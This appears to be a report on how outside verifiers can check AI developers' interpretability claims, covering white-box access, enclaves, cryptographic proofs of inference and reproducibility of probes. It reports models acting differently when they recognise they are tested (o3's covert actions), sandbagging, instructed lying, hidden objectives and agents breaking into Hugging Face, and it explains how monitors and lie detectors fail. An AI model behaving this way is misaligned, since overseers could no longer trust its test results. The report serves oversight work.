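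Most interpretability-based claims are narrow enough to check before AAL-3 audits exist. Those audits would combine deep access with years of monitoring and authority over the whole company. For example, a verifier checking whether a probe for evaluation awareness works on a new model needs only that model's activations for a few weeks. Neither scheme has a level for short-term, deep access to a single model. But Charnock and colleagues say a developer need not offer the same level on every dimension, so a developer and a verifier could agree on white-box access to the model with little information about its training.

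A verifier with full white-box access still has rather weak assurance if it relies only on the developer's statement about which model is on the server.

### What access buys in practice

There is now some experimental evidence on how much access auditors need, though most arguments still rely on intuition. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it got, and how many parameters it had, which they used as a proxy for computing power. Access ranged from the model's output alone, to its token probabilities or raw score, to its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination of resources 64 times.

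More access to a simple classifier did little to improve estimates of how differently it treats two groups. It reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This is expected because the difference in treatment is a property of the classifier's outputs.

Another task was to catch a cheating developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the model's predictions stayed at about 0.5 no matter how much data or computing power they had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. A developer can easily fake a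 yes or no, but it is harder to fake activations that fit both the query and the answer. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so we can learn little about language models from these numbers, though the reasoning may carry over.

The most relevant task was lie detection in four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditors learned from replies to true-or-false questions in which hidden instructions had told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies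 were easier to detect from the text.

The same auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the maximum number of training transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, scores were 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More transcripts generally made this slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditors had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie.

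A developer could reasonably cite these results as grounds for releasing activations from only one layer if the claim concerned a familiar kind of lie and the verifier had good examples of it. One layer would be a poor basis for checking an absence claim, because nobody knows in advance what a hidden objective looks like or, as the test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed, at which layer it will appear. The results also show that more access doesn't make up for a weak method, since an auditor with access to every layer of Llama still couldn't detect when the model was telling an unfamiliar kind of lie.

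Goyal and colleagues hope that auditors and companies will agree to more queries where a company refuses access to a model's internals. For lie detection, extra queries mostly don't make up for the missing access, except on Mistral. They can't verify claims about what causes a model's behavior, because no number of queries will show what the model would do with one of its representations suppressed.

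### Parity with the developer's own evaluators

A regulator could tie outside access to whatever access the developer used itself, rather than fixing a level. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, proposes this rule, called access parity. Under it, external evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's internal evaluations relied on. The developer could refuse only by showing that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative would serve equally well.

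Some tests of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, require more than ordinary black-box access. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow these edits. To test for awareness that the model does not put into words, an evaluator also has to read or change its activations.

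Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive activations by default wherever they reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In practice this would cover every frontier model, because Apollo also says evaluators should now always assume that evaluation awareness is present. It also wants developers that steer their models during safety tests to give outsiders an endpoint that lets them do the same.

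Parity of access between developer and verifier suits interpretability-based claims well. A developer that cites a steering experiment has already built the tools for steering, so it can't easily object that they don't exist. Parity also gives the verifier access to the kind of evidence the claim rests on, and it doesn't require a definition of "grey-box".

The weakness of parity is that a developer that does little interpretability owes outsiders little access. A strict parity rule might even discourage a company from studying its models' internals or citing what it finds. The default for activations partly fixes this, because it applies whether or not the developer looked at them. Parity also has to cover quantity. An outside team with the same tools as the developer's researchers but a fiftieth of the computing time does not have equivalent access in any useful sense.

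### The scale of the work

Suppose that a model has 80 layers and that each activation vector contains 8,192 numbers, stored at 2 bytes each. Saving one vector per layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token

so 10 million tokens need about 13 TB. That may sound like a lot of text, but an AI agent's record of a long task can run to 100,000 tokens, in which case it is only 100 tasks.

A model of this shape might have about 70 billion parameters, which would take up 140 GB. The activations from 10 million tokens are more than 90 times larger than the weights, and sending them over a 1 gigabit per second connection would take about 29 hours. A developer that limits outgoing traffic to prevent theft of its weights can't also let a verifier download this much data. The analysis has to run where the model is hosted, which is one reason for the secure environments that the next section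 describes.

A verifier can often work with much less data. Storing one layer instead of 80 reduces the 13 TB to 164 GB. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply. At this width, 3,000 such averages from one layer take about 50 MB.

Training a new sparse autoencoder is the most demanding of the six operations on the model. Suppose the verifier wants 131,072 features at one layer and uses a billion tokens of text. It can feed that layer's activations to the autoencoder as they arrive and then discard them, which avoids storing the 1.3 petabytes that activations from all 80 layers would take up. Running the model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ in total, which takes about 97 hours on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Training the autoencoder itself adds roughly 9 hours. A frontier model may be many times larger,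 and the computing time would grow roughly in proportion, but a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop a well-funded verifier.

Skilled staff are harder to find. Labeling 131,072 features at one minute each would take a person about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, so in practice a language model writes the labels and people check a sample. Someone also has to learn the developer's software, write prompts that could expose a false claim, build controls and investigate odd results.

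Evaluators' time with models looks short by comparison. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to rerun a probe if the tools are ready on the first day, but it's unlikely to be enough to train an autoencoder and work out what its features mean. The pilots announced in November 2026 are longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, describes six weeks on site in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

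### What outsiders have actually had

For most of the time that developers have cited interpretability, outsiders have worked almost entirely with text. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, and that grey-box and white-box access were "highly limited". A month later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, although some developers had sometimes offered token probabilities or fine-tuning. They relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements.

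According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning. This was an advance because METR could study models that the public had not seen, but written reasoning is still output rather than a view of the model's internals.

Even this kind of access is not routine. Goyal and colleagues point out that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

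In September 2026, several developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that evaluators inside a company can examine more, and under stronger security, than evaluators outside it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Anthropic's own researchers routinely read and steer activations, so access equivalent to an employee's could include both.

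OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Apollo gets selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that access limited to agreed topics falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

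Goodfire is the clearest case of an outsider with access to the internals of a closed frontier model. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer understand its model is different from checking the developer's claims about it.

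As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of an outside verifier steering a closed frontier model or using its activations to test a developer's published claim. Outsiders have done such work on open-weight models, as in the lie-detection study. Verifiers therefore have the methods, but so far they have lacked access to the models that developers' most important claims are about.

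### Why developers refuse

Developers have sometimes denied that outsiders need deep access. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument is plausible for many claims about performance, but it fails for claims about internals, because even the developer can't support those with input-output tests. More often, developers accept that access would help but object to its risks and costs. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and built a matrix that maps types of access to the risks they carry.

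The gravest risk of giving a verifier access is theft of the weights. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse-engineer, and that even token probabilities can reveal its size. The usual safeguard is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. This helps, but Casper and colleagues warn that some outputs, such as certain products of weights and activations, may still allow someone to reconstruct parameters. The risk therefore depends largely on what the verifier can export. A verifier testing a probe can export just one score per prompt, and a verifier testing a causal claim can export just the model's replies. The risk of theft is a strong objection to unrestricted export of internals, but a rather weak one to exporting only these scores or replies.

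Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators remember what they see and those who work with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another, even by accident. Anthropic argues for showing some safety-relevant information to evaluators instead of publishing it, because the information is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, or could help malicious actors. Confidentiality agreements and limits on which staff see what would reduce the risk. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be the greater danger, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they concede that, without legal backing, developers may find it harder to hold outsiders to the rules than their own staff. Still, a verifier can test a probe or a steering result without knowing much about how the developer trained the model.

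Access also creates work for the developer's own staff, who have to set it up, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, so that the parties don't negotiate each evaluation from scratch, and a dedicated member of staff to coordinate it. Even with both, the verifier would still need help from the developer's interpretability researchers, who are few and have other work. Staff have less to do when the verifier uses tools the developer has already built, which is another reason for parity.

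Delay is probably the hardest objection to answer. Twenty business days is a long time when competitors are about to release their own models, and the developer may change the model before the evaluation ends. Deeper access can save some time, because token probabilities give precise estimates from fewer samples. Evaluators who are already inside the company can also start on earlier checkpoints, but they would have to repeat their most important tests on the final weights, so a careful check will sometimes hold up a release. The release should wait if the case for it depends on the interpretability claim, but a company that cites the claim only as minor supporting evidence could release the model and describe the claim as unchecked.

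A developer's refusal to grant access should also affect how others treat its claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, in line with established auditing standards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose what kind of access they had, along with their methods and findings. A verifier that asked for activations but received only text should say so in its report and should not list the developer's interpretability results as confirmed.

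## Examining a model without taking the weights away

To prevent theft of the weights, a developer can keep them on machines it controls and have the verifier visit or send code to run there. But the verifier must then trust the developer about which model it is studying.

### Working on the developer's premises

In the simplest arrangement, the verifier's staff go to the developer's offices, get accounts on its systems and run their analysis there. They can read activations, steer the model and compare checkpoints at full speed, using the same tools as the developer's researchers. The developer can forbid personal devices, log every command and review each file before it leaves the building.

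*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". The pilots at OpenAI suggest it has since become feasible, at least for a few evaluators the developer has picked.

On-site work protects the developer better than the verifier. The developer can put any set of weights in a folder labeled "final", so a careful verifier would check the weight files itself instead of trusting their names. The developer can also read the verifier's prompts and could train a later model to do well on them. A careful verifier would therefore keep some prompts back until the last moment.

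### Sending the code to the model

The verifier can also work remotely by sending a program to the developer's server. The program might run 2,000 prompts through the model, take the activation at layer 40 for the last token of each, and compute its dot product with a given vector. The server runs the program in a sandbox next to the model and returns only the 2,000 scores. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access.

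The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University, works this way with open-weight models. Researchers write an experiment in Python as if the model were on their own computer. The service's software library, NNsight, records which activations the experiment reads or changes and sends those operations to a server that already holds the model. The server runs them and returns the values the researcher asked to keep. Several people can share one copy of the model, which makes experiments on very large models affordable for a university group. Since anyone can download these weights, the service doesn't need to stop users from extracting them. A developer with a closed model would have to add that protection.

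Limiting the amount of data that leaves the server provides much of the protection against theft of the weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain that weights are very large and text outputs small, so a cap on outgoing data makes stealing the weights slow, and that Anthropic has adopted such limits. They add that a commercial service can't easily restrict its text output, which may amount to about a terabyte a day. A verifier's interface is easier to restrict because its results are small. At 4 bytes each, 2,000 scores take up 8 kilobytes, and it would take 17.5 million such results to match the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model.

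A tight cap suits a verifier who knows exactly what to compute, such as the accuracy of the developer's probe on new prompts. It works poorly for a search for hidden objectives, where researchers often need to look through many activations before they know what to ask. The developer could let them browse the activations on its own servers without downloading them, but that is close to on-site work.

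### A fingerprint of the weights

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Changing one letter changes the whole string, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

A file of weights works in the same way. Suppose a developer publishes the fingerprint of its model on 1 March. On 10 March the verifier hashes the weight file on the developer's server, gets the same string and starts the audit. On 1 April the developer releases the model, and the verifier hashes the file that the developer's servers load. If someone has changed even one of the 70 billion weights in the meantime, the string will be different. This procedure is called a hash commitment, and it commits the developer to one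 set of weights without revealing them. The developer publishes the fingerprint before the audit because it could otherwise wait for the results and attach them to another version of the model.

To check an interpretability-based claim, the verifier needs to compare three weight files: the one the developer's researchers studied, the one the verifier examined and the one in use. If the researchers studied early versions, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, a verifier who compared only the last two files could find an exact match even though the claim was based on different weights.

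The fingerprint also has to come from a computer that the verifier trusts, since a doctored program could print the expected string whatever the file contained. Even a correct fingerprint identifies only a file on a disk, and the server may have loaded a different file.

### What a fingerprint misses

A fingerprint is both too strict and too lax as a test of whether two models are the same. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run, might turn a weight of 0.1371 into 0.125. The model may behave much as before, but it gets an entirely new fingerprint. Other changes can substantially alter the model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint.

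| Change | New fingerprint for the weights? | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Yes | Proof that one file came from the other, or a repeat of the tests |
| Routine update by further training | Yes | A repeat of the most important tests |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights in a separate file) | Only if the commitment covers that file | A fingerprint of the adapter |
| New system prompt | No | The prompt, and tests that use it |
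| Shortened context | No | The serving settings |
| Added filter or classifier | No | A separate check of the filter |
| Steering while the model runs | No | The vector and its strength |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company could save money while its interface looks the same. It could use heavier quantisation, skip layers, drop earlier parts of a conversation, allow less reasoning or return a cached answer to a similar question. These are possibilities rather than documented incidents, but a fingerprint of the weights would not detect several of them.

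A new system prompt matters a great deal for claims about evaluation awareness. The prompt is part of the text the model processes, so it can change the activations at every later position. If a developer measured awareness with an empty system prompt and then deployed the model with three pages of customer-service instructions, the weights would match but the measurement might not apply to the deployed model. An added filter is less of a problem. It may block some prompts or replies, which can make the product safer, but it doesn't change the activations for prompts that get through.

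The developer can extend its commitment to cover most of this. In Song's design, the commitment includes the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. Updates are harder to handle, because a fingerprint doesn't show whether the change was trivial or made the audit worthless. After an update, either the verifier has to repeat its main tests or the developer has to present the result as a finding about an older version.

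### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter what runs there. The hardware also holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of which software the enclave has loaded. Anyone can use the manufacturer's public key to check this statement, called an attestation.

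*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes an audit designed around these features. The enclave starts from a published software image, creates a new pair of encryption keys and signs a statement that contains the public key and measurements of the image. The developer checks the statement and uploads the weights in a form that only this enclave can decrypt. The auditor does the same with the test code and data. Neither party sees what the other has loaded.

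The enclave then hashes the weights, the code and the data, runs the code on the model and produces a single overall result. It signs a statement that links the result to the hashes, and the statement goes into a public log. When the developer later serves the model to users, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash does not match the log. Otherwise, it attaches a signed statement to each reply, linking the reply to the prompt, the weights and the audit result. If the model must be quantised, an enclave can do that and certify that the smaller file came from the larger one.

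Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals. The attestation should identify the exact model and audit version. The weights and test data should stay confidential, while their fingerprints and the instructions for building the software are public. Each session should start with empty memory. Users should be able to confirm that a reply came from the audited model. A user might still extract information about the model through its replies.

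The prototype was slow and expensive to run. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which meant running the model on ordinary processors instead of GPUs (the chips that normally run AI models). They chose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and reduced its weights to 4 bits each to fit in memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times covers only the switch from GPUs to ordinary processors, and the enclave adds a further factor of 2.2. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU.

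A steering experiment with 1,000 replies of 500 tokens each would take about 75 hours and cost $29 in the prototype, compared with about 41 minutes and $0.60 on the GPU. A verifier could tolerate waiting three days for one experiment on a small model, but repeated experiments on a large model would take too long.

Enclaves on GPUs should be much faster. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production version might cost as little as 5 times normal inference, and *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing language-model services, puts the overhead of GPU enclaves at only about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chip. Model size is the bigger obstacle. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 TB, enough to fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and the protection has to cover every chip and the connections between them. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves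 could not yet span several GPUs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that the research group FAR.AI co-hosted that May, current versions were still typically impractical for models with several terabytes of weights.

Besides running benchmarks, the auditor's test code could read activations, apply a probe and return only the probe's accuracy, though the prototype did not try this. A pilot protocol in the next section also relies on an enclave. An enclave suits a verifier that wants to keep its prompts secret from the developer, which neither on-site work nor an ordinary remote interface allows.

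Both parties have to trust the hardware manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the machine. Tampering should worry the verifier, because the developer may own the data centre. *Attestable Audits* treats isolation and memory encryption as enough to stop a physical attacker, but the *AViD Workshop 2026* report describes the usual protection against sophisticated physical attacks as limited. The report is probably right where the suspected attacker is a large company with its own hardware engineers. A data centre that neither party owns would help, as would enclosures that record any attempt to open them.

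### Proving a reply mathematically

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, produces zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal nothing about the weights.

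It may seem odd that someone could check a computation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and a classic trick for checking a product gives the flavour. Suppose a provider asserts that AB = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The checker picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

This check takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 8,192, the check takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in 10¹⁹ for a 64-bit prime like the one FlashProve uses.

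In this example the checker has to know all three matrices. A zkSNARK replaces the matrices with commitments and uses more elaborate algebra to test whether the committed values satisfy every equation in the network. The random choices come from a hash of the prover's own commitments, so the prover cannot pick convenient ones and the checker doesn't need to take part.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model. After that, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving took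 about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

Such proofs have become faster rapidly. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same Llama model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At its average rate, FlashProve takes about 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens.

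An overhead of 72 to 94 times still sounds prohibitive, but a provider need not prove every reply. Suppose it secretly uses another model for a fraction f of requests, and a verifier demands proofs for k requests, chosen at random after the replies have gone out. If no false reply can pass, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If f is 1% and k is 300, the chance is 95%. For a service that answers a million requests, 300 proofs would add about 2.4% to the computing bill if each costs 80 times as much as answering a request.

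The assumption that no false reply can pass overstates what the current prototype can do. In *Sable*, a paper on a rival system, Solberg (2026) explains that a FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the one token that follows. Two decent models will often agree on the next token, so a single match is weak evidence of which one produced it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use to choose their words. Solberg's system checks whole replies, including the sampling, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

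Song objects that FlashProve and similar systems prove the wrong computation. Deployed models use floating-point numbers, whose sums vary slightly with the order in which a chip adds them. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so these systems replace the model with an integer version, which Song says "is not what runs". Solberg reports that FlashProve's 4-bit integer model and the 16-bit model rank different tokens first at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable the figure is about 14%.

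The objection does not apply if the provider serves the integer model itself, as Solberg intends. Otherwise it is serious, especially for interpretability, because a developer's probe will have read the original model's activations, and nobody has shown that it gives the same scores on the integer model. Song's alternative keeps the floating-point model unchanged and checks random pieces of its computation, allowing for rounding. By default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, and its main results are for models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

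None of these systems can yet prove anything about a probe, but extending them to do so looks possible. Applying a linear probe takes one extra vector multiplication and steering takes one extra addition, which is trivial next to the rest of the network's computation. At 110 tokens a second, proving a probe's scores on 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens would take about two and a half hours on one GPU. At the same rate, proving the computation on the billion tokens that might be used to train a sparse autoencoder would take about 105 days. The short context window is a more immediate problem, since it would cover only about a hundredth of an AI agent's record of a long task.

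The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's main guarantees. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

### A certified result can still be meaningless

Attestations and proofs establish which computation ran on which weights, but not whether the developer has interpreted the analysis correctly. Suppose an enclave certifies that a particular probe, run on a particular set of weights and prompts, gave an average evaluation-awareness score of 0.02. The verifier now knows that the developer didn't swap the model or edit the number. But if the probe measures evaluation awareness poorly, the score is worthless even though the certificate is valid.

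In a related case, *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) describes a method that lets the publisher of an adapter prove that the adapter contains no hidden channel of a certain type, relative to a monitor the parties declared in advance. The paper calls the assumption that this monitor is the one that matters for safety "a declared premise, not a proved one". Choosing a probe for evaluation awareness involves a similar premise, which only tests of the probe itself can support.

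### What works on frontier models today

On-site work and remote interfaces can handle the largest models now, because the verifier uses the machines the developer already runs them on. Fingerprints work for models of any size. Enclaves are practical for smaller models but generally not yet for the largest. FlashProve has handled a 400-billion-parameter model, but only for short texts and in an integer version, and Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress". All the enclave and proof experiments described above used open-weight models.

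Until the newer methods mature, rerunning some of the deployed model's replies is probably the best way to check whether it is the audited model. *TOPLOC* does this with compact fingerprints of activations that tolerate differences in hardware and the order of arithmetic. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Song points out that such methods need the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed, which a customer never has. A verifier working on the developer's premises could have all of them.

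Such a verifier could send a few hundred prompts through ordinary customer accounts and save the replies. It could then run the same prompts on the committed weights and check whether the replies match, allowing for small numerical differences. The developer would have to disclose the system prompt, settings and seed for each request. The developer should not know beforehand which accounts belong to the verifier, because it could then route those accounts to the audited model and everyone else to a different one.

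## Repeating the developer's analysis

Once a verifier has the right model, it can try to reproduce the developer's result. Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer reports that a probe separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, and that the model stops refusing when researchers suppress the direction the probe found.

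The main number for such a probe is usually its AUROC, as in the lie-detection study above. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a random dangerous request scores higher than a random harmless one. If three dangerous requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the dangerous request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of dangerous requests the probe catches against the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold moves from strict to lax.

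### Three levels of repetition

The verifier can rerun the developer's code on the same model and prompts. If the developer reported an AUROC of 0.97 for a probe and the rerun gives 0.97, the developer didn't invent or mistype the number, and no undocumented step produced it. But a rerun will repeat any mistake in the code, and it can't show whether the developer picked prompts that made the probe look good.

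A verifier can rule out the possibility that a result depends on lucky or selective prompts by applying the same method to its own data. It might disguise some dangerous requests as fiction and include harmless questions about vaccines or the history of anthrax. This can still miss a flaw in the method. For example, a probe that responds to biological vocabulary rather than to dangerous requests will do well if all of the verifier's harmless prompts are about cooking.

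The most demanding level is to reach the same conclusion by a different method, such as by using activation patching to find what causes refusals. If the two methods agree, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of probing. A disagreement is harder to interpret because either method may be wrong, as when Anthropic's verbalizer and sparse autoencoder disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview.

Even plain reruns of an analysis often fail. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people, and found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of them. This is a strict measure, since one failed checklist item in any of three automated runs was enough, and it mostly describes work by AI agents. Many failures were mundane, such as missing software packages. In one project, the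 reported correlation was 0.66 but the rerun produced 0.72, because the original analysis had used only a subset of the examples.

In the same study, an AI agent that had the code and could run it agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% when the researchers took away the code or the ability to run it. With full access, the agent found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found, plus 51 they had missed. The experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, so the time required is not a good reason to skip the rerun.

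### What the developer must hand over

A published paper rarely contains enough detail to repeat the work. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Haiku 3.5 selects a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes outside researchers' attempt to repeat this on small open models. They reproduced the shape of an important curve but could not find the internal features that were supposed to hold the planned word. The original report gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so they had to guess them. Because they used different models, their failure to find the features doesn't refute the original finding, but it would have been more informative if the original work had been better documented.

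For the refusal claim, a verifier would need the following.

| Item | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | To confirm that the developer's researchers studied this model |
| Layer and token position | A probe fitted at layer 40 may give meaningless scores at layer 50 |
| Prompts and their labels, including discarded ones | To see whether selection improved the result |
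| Code and text-generation settings | To rerun the analysis and look for mistakes |
| The trained probe or autoencoder | Retraining may produce a different one |
| Random seeds | To separate chance variation from error |
| Thresholds and steering strengths, with the dates they were set | To see whether the developer chose them after seeing the results |
| Failed attempts | To judge how likely a success was by luck |
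| Control results | To see whether suppressing an irrelevant direction also stops refusals |

Developers have the most reason to leave out failed attempts. If a worthless probe has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that tries 20 has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Bai and colleagues also ask for the original research plan, so that a checker can notice when researchers replaced the planned method with one that gave better results.

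Generation settings can affect whether a result replicates. In a toy experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers report that this result apparently cannot be replicated through Anthropic's public interface because it is sensitive to the sampling settings.

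Some of these items, such as a refusal probe, may be risky to publish. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the tools for auditing a refusal mechanism could also help an attacker find and disable it. A developer could still give the probe to a verifier under a confidentiality agreement.

### The same training data, different features

If the developer based its claim on a sparse autoencoder, a verifier might train a new one and look for the same "dangerous request" feature, but the new autoencoder may well lack it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting values. They paired the 32,768 features of one with those of the other as closely as they could, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction.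 They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

Only 42% of the features were shared. With an autoencoder of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they were not all noise. An older design, ReLU with a sparsity penalty, was more stable than TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features for each activation.

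The problem looks less serious in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose used. Most features came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstructions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Their directions also covered much the same region of activation space in each run, which suggests that the autoencoders were dividing up the same region differently.

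Gerasimov and colleagues then built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often across runs. The new autoencoders were more stable and reconstructed activations about as well as the original ones. A developer could do the same, or at least report how often the feature it relies on reappears.

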